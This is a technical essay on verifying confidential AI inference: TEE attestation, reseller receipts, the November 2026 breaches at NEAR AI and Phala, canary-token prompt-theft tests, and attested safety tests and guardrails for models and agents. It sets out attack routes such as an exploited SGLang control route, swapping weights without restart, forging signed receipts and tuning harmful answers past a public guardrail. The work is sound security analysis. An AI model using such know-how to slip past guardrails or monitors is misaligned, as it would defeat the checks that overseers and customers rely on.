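Chantasantitam and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than usual, one who controls the host machine and can also exploit bugs inside the virtual machine, for instance to redirect the program or corrupt the addresses to which it writes. They rely on the processor to keep code read-only, refuse to run data as code and protect return addresses. They trust the chip and its firmware, and exclude physical attacks, side channels and attempts to shut the service down. They proved by machine that the monitor's individual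 checks meet their specifications, but they didn't prove this for the whole monitor.

EVOLVE was tested on Intel TDX with decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which was 29 MB. On average, a request took 1.07 times as long as without EVOLVE for the decision trees and 2.13 times as long for the neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times. The added delay was at most about 1.9 milliseconds because these models finish almost immediately. But each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so a computation with a billion of them would take more than eight minutes longer. A language model would need a much faster way to monitor its writes.

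The prototype also avoids the loading problem that Modelwrap solves. The researchers compiled each model's weights into the program, so the measurement covers them from the start. This is practical for 29 MB of weights but hardly for 554 GB.

The flags also don't cover writes to the large model's own weights. The only forbidden writes are those to the input, to the monitor and its records, and to the output by the wrong model. Unless the memory holding the weights is read-only, an attacker could alter the large model, let it answer, and still get four flags of 1. The verifier would know that the large model's code had written the output, but not that the weights were still the ones measured at launch.

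EVOLVE does establish a very small exclusivity claim, that nothing else wrote this particular output, but only for one request in one virtual machine.

EVOLVE can't yet check the models that Tinfoil serves, because its monitor doesn't detect memory writes made on a GPU and NVIDIA's drivers need a full operating-system kernel, which EVOLVE doesn't support. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest extending EVOLVE to software that runs language models on the CPU alone. On GPUs, a customer who wants evidence about the computation itself would need methods that repeat it or prove it cryptographically.

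## Phala and NanoGPT receipts when another machine runs the model

Tinfoil's method and EVOLVE both produce evidence about the machine that runs the model. A customer who buys through a reseller never connects to that machine, and the signature on the answer may come from a different machine. NanoGPT, a reseller, passes requests for some of the models it labels "TEE" to another service, RedPill. RedPill's gateway runs in a TEE but doesn't run the model. It forwards each request to an upstream provider, such as Tinfoil, NEAR AI or Chutes, and signs a receipt when the answer comes back.

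RedPill's receipts follow a format documented by Phala, a company that runs a similar gateway. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) explains that companies running models in TEEs offer different kinds of proof, some for each model's machine and others only for a router. The gateway checks these proofs and issues one type of receipt, so customers don't have to learn to check every kind. However, two receipts that look alike can rest on very different evidence.

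### One question on its way to the model and back

Suppose the customer with the question about savings now sends it through NanoGPT and chooses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The text passes through several hands, and can be different after each:

`question: customer –Q1→ NanoGPT –Q2→ gateway –Q3→ upstream`

`answer: customer ←A3– NanoGPT ←A2– gateway ←A1– upstream`

NanoGPT can read Q1 and adapts it before forwarding, so Q2 is a different string of bytes. NanoGPT signs nothing. But a reseller doesn't have to see the text. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) describes a program for customers of Venice, another reseller, that encrypts the prompt on the customer's own machine with a key from the gateway's attestation, so Venice forwards text it can't read.

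The gateway reads the text even if the customer has encrypted it this way, because it decrypts the text inside its own TEE. According to Phala's *Attested Routing*, the gateway removes the customer's routing instructions before it sends the request on as Q3. The upstream also needs the plain text to run the model, and the gateway is supposed to check beforehand whether the upstream handles that text inside a TEE.

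The upstream returns an answer, A1, to the gateway. The gateway may process it further, then sends the result, A2, to NanoGPT and signs the receipt. NanoGPT normally rebuilds the answer once more, and the customer sees the final version, A3.

The main part of the receipt is a log of events. Phala's *Receipt* lists seven types, of which these four matter most to a customer:

- `request.received` contains the hash of Q2, the request as it reached the gateway.
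- `route.selected` contains a label for the route that the gateway chose.
- `upstream.verified` contains the result of the gateway's check on the upstream, whether that check was compulsory, the model's name, and the ID of a session, which is a separate record of the evidence.
- `response.returned` contains the hash of A2, the answer as it left the gateway.

The other three contain hashes of versions in between, including Q3 and A1. If the hashes of A1 and A2 differ, the customer knows the gateway changed the answer, but not how.

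Unlike an AIR receipt, this receipt has no field for a weight hash. Its `model` field contains the model name that the gateway's client, here NanoGPT, requested. If NanoGPT sold gpt-oss-120b but ordered the smaller gpt-oss-20b from RedPill, the customer could find the smaller model's name in the receipt, which NanoGPT can't alter. But the customer can't tell from this field whether the upstream ran the model NanoGPT ordered.

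A valid receipt can also record a failed check. In July 2026, Phala's gateway still carried models whose upstreams had no attestation, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Phala's *Provider Verification* explains that receipts for these models contained `result: failed` and `required: false`. The gateway signed these receipts like any others. By November, Phala's gateway refused to forward a request unless the check had succeeded, and NanoGPT describes the same rule for RedPill.

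### Which bytes the customer can match

The customer has Q1 and A3, but the receipt covers neither, unless NanoGPT passes the answer on unchanged.

The customer can't check the question against the receipt, because the hash in `request.received` is of Q2, which the customer doesn't have. In the earlier savings example, the customer could at least confirm that the server had received the right words. Here, the hash of the customer's own question differs from the one in the receipt even when everyone is honest, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. If NanoGPT added an instruction to recommend a certain bank, the gateway would hash and sign the request with that instruction included, and the customer would see a mismatch, just as they would without the instruction.

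Answers are easier to check. NanoGPT ordinarily rebuilds a reply before sending it in one piece, for example to add the price or repair a tool call (a request by the model to use an outside program). A customer can instead get the original, A2, byte for byte by sending a header that turns on what NanoGPT calls exact mode. In exact mode, NanoGPT also stops retrying empty replies and trying other providers. In ordinary mode, one question may set off several model runs, and the customer sees only the last.

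Even without exact mode, streamed replies, which arrive a few words at a time, generally match their receipts. To check one, the customer has to hash the whole stream, including the technical data at the end, so a stream that breaks off can't be verified. Gemma 4 31B is an exception, because NanoGPT always rewrites its replies and doesn't offer exact mode for it. A customer can get a validly signed receipt for a Gemma answer but can't connect it to the text on the screen.

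Anyone who checks only the signature will miss all this. NanoGPT's example program from July 2026, for an older type of signature, hashed its own request and reply and printed the results. It then verified the signature without comparing those hashes with the signed ones.

### Checking the gateway

Phala sets out five steps for the customer's software:

1. It sends the gateway a fresh nonce and verifies the quote that comes back. The quote must cover the nonce and the gateway's set of public keys. The software also checks the measured hash of the file that specifies which programs the gateway runs.
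2. It sends the prompt only over an encrypted connection that ends at a key from this set.
3. It fetches the receipt and verifies the signature with a receipt-signing key from the same set.
4. It hashes the exact request and response and compares the results with the receipt.
5. It confirms that the check on the upstream was compulsory and succeeded. It then fetches the session, verifies the evidence in it and makes sure that the session was valid when the gateway served the answer.

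A customer of NanoGPT can't do all of this. The customer's connection ends at NanoGPT, so only NanoGPT can check that the next connection ends at the gateway's attested key. The request hash won't match either. The customer can still verify the gateway's quote, the receipt's signature, the session and, with exact mode or a suitable stream, the response hash. The example program in NanoGPT's November guide isn't enough for this, because it looks for the nonce and the keys in the quote without verifying the quote's signature. Without that check, the quote could be any bytes that NanoGPT chose to supply.

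Phala calls a receipt event by itself "an assertion by the attested gateway". The quote and the signature show that the gateway's software wrote `result: verified`. The customer's software has only this signed statement that the gateway examined the upstream, and hasn't examined the upstream itself. A gateway with a bug, or with a lax rule about which upstreams pass, could sign the same statement with the same key.

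The session exists so the customer can repeat the check. According to Phala, it contains the upstream's identity, the key that the gateway used to reach it, a list of claims and the evidence behind them. The session's ID is a hash of the whole document, and the receipt's signature covers the ID, so the gateway can't replace the evidence afterwards without the customer noticing.

But the session can't prove that this particular prompt went to that upstream. The gateway is supposed to ensure this through channel binding, which means sending the prompt only over a connection secured with a key from the session. Customers have to trust the gateway's code to do this, because they can't observe the connection and the receipt doesn't include the upstream's signature on the answer.

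It therefore matters whether anyone has read that code. The attestation report links to a source repository, but the gateway's software supplies the link, and Phala's *Attestation report* warns against trusting it. The customer needs reference values from an independent source, in this case a list of reviewed releases.

Two outside reviews in 2026 found reasons for caution. In one, Bednar examined the Phala-operated gateway behind Venice in August and found that it built its program at startup, partly from files left over from earlier runs, so the measurement didn't determine exactly which code was running. The settings also allowed someone to install a key for remote login with full rights, and the attestation didn't show whether anyone had. Bednar examined Venice's route rather than RedPill's route for NanoGPT, but the receipts from both depend on the same kind of software.

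The other review is *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry run by Andrew Miller that tests such services every day. Miller noted that Phala's verification library read statements from NVIDIA's and Intel's attestation services without checking their signatures. An example in Phala's July documentation names this library as the upstream's verifier. With this fault, a gateway running the library as written could accept a forged statement and sign `verified`. Phala may have fixed the fault since.

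### Evidence about the machine that runs the model

Each claim in a session has a status of asserted, refuted or unknown, and Phala's *TCB and Claims* tells customers to treat "unknown" as not proven. Each claim also has a source, because a claim backed by the hardware deserves more trust than one the upstream made without that backing. One claim is that the weights and their number format match a reviewed chain of origin. This is what customers most want to know, but Phala acknowledges that there is generally no proof of it.

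What else a receipt proves depends on where the request is sent. On 12 November 2026, NanoGPT found that RedPill was sending gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B to Tinfoil, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to NEAR AI, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6-27B to Chutes.

For Tinfoil, the session contained no hardware evidence, and the status of the GPU claim was unknown. This is odd, since Tinfoil's own attestation covers the weights. With the session alone, a customer can't recheck the gateway's `verified` result and has to trust it. The customer could fetch the attestation from Tinfoil and, if the session includes the upstream connection's key, look for the same key in the attestation.

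For NEAR AI, the GPU claim was also unknown, and the evidence covered only NEAR AI's gateway, not the machine running the model. So there were two gateways in a row, with the first checking the second. Bednar argues that such a chain can work because a customer who has verified one machine's code can rely on it to check the next machine. I think the weak point is how strictly each machine checks the next.

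Sound evidence about a gateway does not prove that the right model is answering behind it. In 2026, Miller found that NEAR AI's gateway had no list of permitted software for the machines behind it, so any Intel TDX machine with current firmware would pass, whatever program it ran. On 5 May, a stricter client program that compared model names detected that NEAR AI had answered a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

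Chutes let the customer check the most. Each session covered one instance (a running copy of the model server), and the customer could request new evidence with its own nonce and find the same instance in it. However, the gateway encrypted the prompt with a key from Chutes' list of instances, not from the Intel quote, so the quote could be genuine while the key belonged to another machine.

On 19 November, neither of these Chutes models was available. NanoGPT was withholding eight catalogue entries until the measurements of the protected machines had been independently verified. The entries were the ordinary and "thinking" versions of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, plus Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6-27B. NanoGPT described the suspension as temporary. The suspension came in the same month as the breaches at NEAR AI and Phala. The other three models from the list of 12 November were not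 withheld, and unless RedPill had changed their routes, their sessions contained no hardware evidence about the machine running the model.

Some "TEE" answers have no receipt. When NanoGPT sends a request directly to Tinfoil or Chutes, nobody signs the reply, and the customer can check only the service's attestation. A header on each reply shows whether a signature is available.

Customers also have to save their receipts quickly. In NanoGPT's tests, receipts were gone within a day, and only the account that made the request can fetch them. Phala's *Trust Boundary* likewise warns that receipts are not a permanent public log. An auditor working a month later depends on what the customer saved, which should include the session and the gateway's attestation report. Without its session, a receipt contains only the hash of evidence that may no longer exist.

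### What the customer may say about the model

The table follows the request from the customer to the model. Each row also covers the answer on its way back.

| Hop | What is signed | What the signature supports | What the customer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to NanoGPT | Nothing | Nothing | NanoGPT adds nothing harmful to the question and, where the bytes don't match the receipt, doesn't distort the answer |
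| NanoGPT to RedPill's gateway | Hashes of the request that the gateway received and the response that it returned | The gateway returned exactly these bytes to a request with this hash | The request contained the customer's question, and the gateway's software is honest |
| Gateway to upstream | The gateway's log of the route and its check, with the session's ID | The gateway recorded a successful check, which the customer can repeat if the session contains the evidence | The gateway sent this request over the connection it had checked |
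| Upstream's entry point to the machine running the model | Nothing in the receipt; for some upstreams, the session includes a quote from this machine | Where there is such a quote, a genuine TEE started software with this measurement | The machine loaded the right weights and produced this answer; for NEAR AI, everything about the machine |

Suppose the customer requested a streamed answer from gpt-oss-120b on 12 November, saved the records in time, and every check it could run succeeded. It can then say that RedPill's gateway, running software with a known measurement, received a request for gpt-oss-120b, recorded a successful check of Tinfoil and returned exactly these bytes. gpt-oss-120b may well have written them, but the receipt doesn't prove it, because the customer still has to trust that the gateway checked Tinfoil properly and used the connection it checked, and that Tinfoil loaded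 the right weights.

The customer could also identify the server software on the machine running the model if the session included an attestation quote from that machine and the customer had a reviewed measurement to compare it with. The customer could identify the weights only if that measurement covered them, as Tinfoil's does. The gateway's claim would still be the only evidence that this machine answered.

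## The November 2026 breaches at NEAR AI and Phala

NEAR AI and Phala, which both serve models from TEEs, each suffered a break-in that came to light in November 2026. NEAR AI's protected machine was running the intended software, but that software had a flaw. Phala's server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Neither intruder had to extract a key from a chip.

### An intruder inside the measured software

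According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs NEAR AI's models, to run code on one inference server. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode, which even NEAR AI isn't supposed to be able to read. From there the intruder reached other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents, which weren't running in a TEE.

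NEAR AI replaced its credentials, fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to the SGLang project. It also acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) pointed out on 10 November that the company hadn't said which SGLang versions had the flaw, or whether it had contacted the people whose requests went through the server that day. The company also hadn't said whether the server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which uses a model in NEAR AI's TEEs.

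Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, also reports two faults of NEAR AI's own. SGLang has control routes, which are addresses that let an administrator manage the running server. One of them accepts new weights and could run data it received as code, so an administrator password is meant to protect it. NEAR AI's configurations never set one. The only barrier left was NEAR AI's proxy, the program that passes customers' requests to SGLang, and a bug in the proxy let an outside request reach a control route. Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November. In its report, NEAR AI blames SGLang, which is accurate but incomplete, since a password or a sound proxy would probably have kept the intruder out.

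### Would a receipt from that day have verified?

The answer is probably yes. Neither NEAR AI nor Miller addresses the question, so this is an inference from what the hardware measures and where the signing key is likely to be.

The hardware had measured the server's software at startup, before the intruder got in, so even a quote with a fresh nonce would have contained that same measurement. It would also have matched the reference value, because the vulnerable version of SGLang was the one NEAR AI had chosen to run.

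In the usual design, as Miller describes it, a proxy inside the TEE decrypts each request and passes it to the model server. The proxy probably holds the signing key. The intruder was running code in the model server and could have replaced an answer without needing the key, because the proxy would have hashed and signed the false text. If the intruder could also read the proxy's memory, they could have copied the key and signed receipts for answers that NEAR AI's machines never gave.

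NEAR AI reports only that the intruder could observe requests on that server. If the intruder did nothing more, that day's receipts identified the correct model, even though the conversations were no longer private. But if the intruder had replaced an answer, its receipt would have looked the same. EVOLVE is designed for this kind of attacker, but it can't yet monitor a language model on a GPU.

Reaching NEAR AI through RedPill would not have protected a customer any better. On 12 November, NanoGPT found that RedPill's evidence covered only NEAR AI's gateway, so a receipt could record a successful check regardless of what was happening on the server behind the gateway.

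The fix presumably changed the measurement, so verifiers can now refuse the old one. Refusing it is less helpful for receipts that customers have already saved. An auditor could reject every receipt with the old measurement, but that would discard months of genuine records. Rejecting only those from 6 to 8 November means relying on the times in the receipts, which the compromised machine may have written.

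### New weights without a restart

SGLang can accept new weights without a restart, which lets developers quickly try each new version of a model during training, for example. This ability would weaken a receipt even if SGLang had no bugs. The problem is separate from the break-in, and neither NEAR AI nor Miller reports that the intruder changed any model's weights.

Suppose a server starts on Monday with an approved model and uses Tinfoil's method to check the weights as it loads them. On Tuesday, somebody sends the server different weights over the network. These don't pass through the verified disk, so the kernel doesn't check them. The server is still running the measured program, which is working as its developers intended. On Wednesday, the customer gets an answer from Tuesday's weights and a quote with Monday's measurement. If the software computes the weight hash only at startup,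 as in Duddu and He's design, the receipt also contains Monday's hash.

A password keeps outsiders away from this feature, but the operator may well know the password. The verifier therefore has to establish that the server can't accept new weights at all. The measured configuration can show this, but only if it includes the relevant option and someone reads it.

Alternatively, the software could hash the weights again after each update and put the new hash in later receipts. Intel TDX also has registers where software can add entries but not remove them while the machine is running. A server could record each update in these registers. The customer would then need a quote generated after the update, because one from startup wouldn't contain the entry.

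### Two million prompts with bait

A receipt can't show whether somebody copied a prompt along the way, because copying doesn't change the prompt. HD Moore, head of research at the security company Dragos, looked for copying with canary tokens. A canary token is a secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a link found nowhere else or a key to an empty account at Amazon's cloud service. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos put these tokens into about two million prompts to AI services from July to November. Each token was in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could trace each use to the model, router and privacy setting involved.

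Attackers had been stealing data from three hosting providers, from one of them since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the provider had rejected some of these requests before a model ran. Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. This is unconfirmed, but it would explain why a customer's privacy setting made no difference. Real customers' requests went through the same systems, and Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) reports that Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

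Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on an open marketplace for AI inference offered models at the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened the links from about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or for "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing them. Some of the prompts whose links it opened had gone to American companies that resell the lab's models.

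One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens, the units of text that a model reads, to every prompt. This is a real case of the earlier savings example, although The Hacker News doesn't report what the tokens were.

Planting keys in prompts as bait can therefore test only a small part of the exclusivity claim, that nobody copied the prompt. It can disprove the claim but not prove it, because a thief who reads the prompts without using the keys triggers no alarm. The method also can't detect a copy of the weights, or a training run that never leads anyone to use the keys.

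OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to many providers, responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It announced that it had dropped three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also removed 125 endpoints (each is one provider's entry point for one model) from its zero-retention list. Some belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter removed the others as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. It planned to run similar tests continually, check whether providers forward requests to third parties, and require validation before restoring an endpoint to the list.

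KBY Technologies notes that neither Dragos nor OpenRouter had named its three providers or confirmed that the two groups were the same. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, OpenRouter still hadn't identified the providers it dropped. Miller, citing a post on X, writes that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

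### Phala's server in developer mode

Phala published a preliminary incident report, which OpenRouter links to, and a detailed one. Miller draws on the detailed report and connects the breach to Moore's study. According to Miller, the intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller thinks a TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

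OpenRouter had been Phala's main source of traffic, with 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month up to 11 November and none after that. If Phala was among the three dropped providers, then providers that use TEEs were overrepresented, since Miller estimates that together they handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. But one company out of three is too little evidence to conclude that TEEs make a service less safe, especially when the TEE wasn't working as intended.

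Whether a receipt would have verified depends on what the bypass mode turned off, which Miller doesn't specify. The following is again an inference.

If the model server was running without a working TEE, it couldn't have produced a genuine quote for its own software, so a customer checking that server directly would have noticed. A gateway in a TEE could still have signed a receipt for the answer, as Phala's did in July for upstreams without attestation. Only a customer who read the result of the upstream check would then have seen the problem. If the gateway was in a bypass mode that skipped this check, the receipt might have recorded the check as successful.

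If the server was running a developer version of the system software inside a TEE, the quote would have been genuine but would have contained the developer version's measurement. A verifier with a list of approved production versions would have rejected the quote, but one that checked only the signatures would have accepted it. Developer versions often allow remote login, so an intruder might also have been able to reach the signing key.

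A strict verifier therefore had some chance of catching the fault at Phala, but almost none at NEAR AI, because the measurement there was the approved one.

An earlier incident at Phala also illustrates the difference. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that in June an attacker used a flaw in Phala Cloud, the company's hosting service, to add a malicious startup script to some customers' confidential virtual machines. The script may have read secrets that the machines had decrypted. In the Phala model servers that Miller examined in May, the measurement covered this kind of script. If it also did on the affected machines, the attack changed their measurements, and customers could have detected the change by comparing the measurements with the expected values.

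### What outside reviewers had flagged and missed

Volunteers had noticed parts of both problems. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. In August, Miller recounts, teemoon reported that SGLang's control routes required no password. In September it added that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching those routes. It did not notice that one route could run code, or that a bug in the proxy let requests through. teemoon later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door" and missed both steps of the attack.

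At Phala, warning signs were visible at least six months before the November breach. Miller's registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, gives each service a stage based on a checklist that covers backdoors, control over the service and whether outsiders can see upgrades. Stage 0 means the service fails an important requirement. The ratings below date from mid-May 2026.

| Service | Rating | Main reason |
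|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Stage 1 | Changes to its configuration appear on a public blockchain |
| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | The settings that the operator can change don't affect the path of the prompt |
| Phala's models, through RedPill | Stage 0 | They start from developer images that let the operator log in |
| Chutes, through RedPill | Stage 0 | It exposes too little evidence to check |
| Venice | Stage 0 to 1 for its infrastructure | The rating depends on which company runs the model |

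On 5 May, Miller had found that all the Phala models on RedPill started from developer images, with a script that could install the operator's login key. Customers could see the images in the measurement and refuse to use the service, but no check on their side could make it safe. Phala could have closed this path by switching to its production image but hadn't yet done so. Miller doesn't say whether the server breached in November used one of these images. Miller also notes that Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode.

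NEAR AI's better rating assumed that customers used a strict client program, which refuses a changed configuration until somebody reviews it. That helps against an operator who secretly replaces the software, but not against a flaw that the reviewers missed. The ratings also go out of date quickly. By November, NanoGPT had found that Chutes gave RedPill's customers more evidence than Tinfoil or NEAR AI did.

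Reviewers missed a flaw at Venice too. Venice encrypts each answer with a key that travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and its own server rewrites the field containing that key. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers. The researcher KTibow reported the flaw in November, after four volunteer reviews of the same code since March. Miller admits that one of those reviews was his own, and two were by Bednar.

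After its breach, NEAR AI stressed that its code, dependencies and deployment configurations remain public "so that anyone can verify what is running". The evidence partly supports this. teemoon could see the missing password only because NEAR AI published its configurations, and Miller could see Phala's developer images only because the hardware measured them. An ordinary closed service would have given outsiders neither clue.

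But verifying what is running is much easier than finding out whether it is safe. The missing password had been on record for about three months and still had not been set when the attack began. Attackers can also read public code, and they need only one way in. Miller knows of one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 review of a component that both NEAR AI and Phala use. He knows of no bug bounty that covers any private inference provider. In practice, a few volunteers have done most of the checking, and the companies were free to ignore their warnings.

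## Linking a safety test or guardrail to the model that answers

A regulator who approves a model after a safety test needs to know that customers are getting that model. So does a hospital that chose a service because of its test results. A receipt alone doesn't settle this, so the usual solution is the one that Duddu and colleagues suggested, a second attestation for the test:

`test record = Sign(weight hash, H(test set), score)`

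If a receipt contains the same weight hash as a signed test score, and both signatures are sound, the model that answered has the same weights as the model that got the score.

### Laminator and PAL\*M

Many developers publish model cards, short documents on a model's intended use, training data and test scores, but readers have to trust that the developer's entries are accurate. Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues, has TEEs produce and sign the entries instead. It calls the signed record of a single answer an inference card.

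Someone still has to vouch for the test set, because its hash doesn't show whether the questions are good. Someone also has to approve the programs that run in the TEEs. Laminator's verifier keeps a list of these programs and what each may attest to, so a program for describing datasets can't sign a test score.

The prototype used Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE that protects one program at a time, and small classifiers with at most 14.7 million parameters. Signing a test score added at most 0.35% to the test's running time. Signing a single prediction in hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds, which for the smallest model was nearly 40 times as long as making the prediction.

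PAL\*M extended the method to language models, on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. A large dataset may not fit into the TEE's memory, so the program reads records from the operator's disk as it needs them, often in random order. The operator could change a record after the program had hashed the dataset but before it used that record. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment of reading, together with its position, and multiply the results:

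`dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod q`

Here q is a very large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the program can read the records in random order. But if the program asks for record 3 and the operator supplies record 7, the dataset hash changes.

PAL\*M also covers fine-tuning and quantization. The TEE signs the hashes of the model before and after each change, so a verifier can trace a served model back to an earlier one. The earlier model's test score doesn't carry over to the new model, which has a different weight hash and needs its own test.

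With the questions in memory, running Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B through the multiple-choice exam MMLU took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73. A single answer slowed down much more, from 15 seconds to 43, mostly because the program hashed all the weights first. In a chat of 50 questions it hashed them only once, and the total rose from 227 to 256 seconds.

### Attestable Audits in three steps

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned the idea into a full procedure for developers, auditors and users who don't trust one another. The auditor and the regulator first agree on a test program and a set of questions. The procedure then has three steps:

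1. Preparing the model. This step is optional. The developer checks a TEE's attestation and sends it the encrypted weights. The TEE quantizes the model, signs the hashes of the full and the smaller version, and publishes the record in a public log.
2. Running the benchmark. A new TEE receives the encrypted weights from the developer and the encrypted test from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the test and the model can't interfere with the measurements. It publishes only the overall score, with a signed record of the model and the test.
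3. Attesting later answers. Another TEE downloads these records and includes them in its own attestation. The developer loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the weight hash doesn't match the records. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement containing the weight hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

A user who gets a harmful answer can show this statement to the regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

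According to the paper's text, the record in the second step ties the score to the model and the test. But the pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the score unsigned next to them. Anyone who implemented it literally would leave the score open to tampering.

In the threat model, attackers may intercept and alter network traffic, take snapshots of memory, restore a machine to an earlier state and exploit side channels. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial of service and trust the hardware vendor. For their prototype, the vendor is Amazon, which also runs the data centre.

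The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU and with the weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic answers).

| | In the TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
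| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries on XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of using a TEE at 2.2 times that of the processor alone and 21.7 times that of the GPU. The second figure seems to compare the processor without the TEE to the GPU, because the prices in the table make the TEE about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The researchers expected a TEE with a GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times.

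Newer hardware has a lower overhead. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports under 5% for a TEE with an H100. The team used this setup for the first test of a company's closed model on another organisation's secret prompts. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The nonprofit AVERI encrypted the prompts so that Google never saw them, and judged the answers without seeing the model's weights.

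AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The test covered only the second of Schnabl and colleagues' steps. In Ansari's review, Google's Vertex AI was among the services without attested answers, so a business using Gemini there can't connect an answer to the weights AVERI tested.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

An operator can also make a service safer without changing the model by adding a guardrail, a program that checks requests and answers and blocks those that break its rules. Customers normally can't tell whether the guardrail ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a guardrail ran in an agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks.

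The developer puts an open-source guardrail into a wrapper program, and the TEE measures both at startup. The developer then loads its own agent, including its secret prompts, which the hardware doesn't measure. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, so the guardrail sees its inputs, tool calls and outputs. For each answer, the TEE signs this statement:

`attestation = Sign_chip(measurement of wrapper and guardrail, H(input, response))`

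The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and hashes the saved conversation. The agent stays private, and the developer can change it without repeating a test, so the attestation doesn't show which agent or model wrote the answer. An attested test, by contrast, ties its result to the weights but not to the filters around them.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They simulated forgeries by changing the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer, and verification caught all of them. Generating answers and running guardrails took 25 to 38% longer than without a TEE. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the whole guardrail system had to fit into memory.

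No language model ran inside the TEE. The wrapper called outside services for GPT-5.1, which the agent used, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The attestation can prove that the wrapper sent the text for checking and applied the returned verdict, but not which model gave the verdict. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust these services. In their demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the hash covers only the agent's response, so a developer could present a signed "yes" to a harmless question as the answer to a dangerous one.

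Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard recognized only 54% of the unsafe examples, and Loki, a fact-checking program, missed 19% of the false ones. The attestation would still be valid in these cases, because the guardrail did run. A malicious developer can also practise on a copy of the public guardrail until harmful answers get through. A bug in the wrapper might also let the agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail, so they suggest limiting the developer's part to prompts that can't run as code.

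*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) checks an agent's actions rather than its text. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials under the EU's AI Act after which the authority must provide written proof of what happened. For each task, KNOX lists the permitted tool calls and the applicable privacy laws. A monitor in the TEE blocks actions that don't comply, and the TEE signs a record of every verdict along with the weight hash. The attestations add less than 1% to the running time. But another language model judges whether an action complies with the law, so a signed verdict can be wrong, just like Llama Guard's.

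### From a passed test to a safe answer

A customer can't conclude that an answer is safe just because its receipt is valid and the receipt's weight hash matches a model that passed a safety test.

The operator may run the model with different settings from those used in the test. Schnabl and colleagues ran ToxicChat at a temperature of 0.3, with a system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant. The signed statement for a later answer has no field for the temperature or the system prompt. A verifier would have to look for them in the measured software, which may not contain them.

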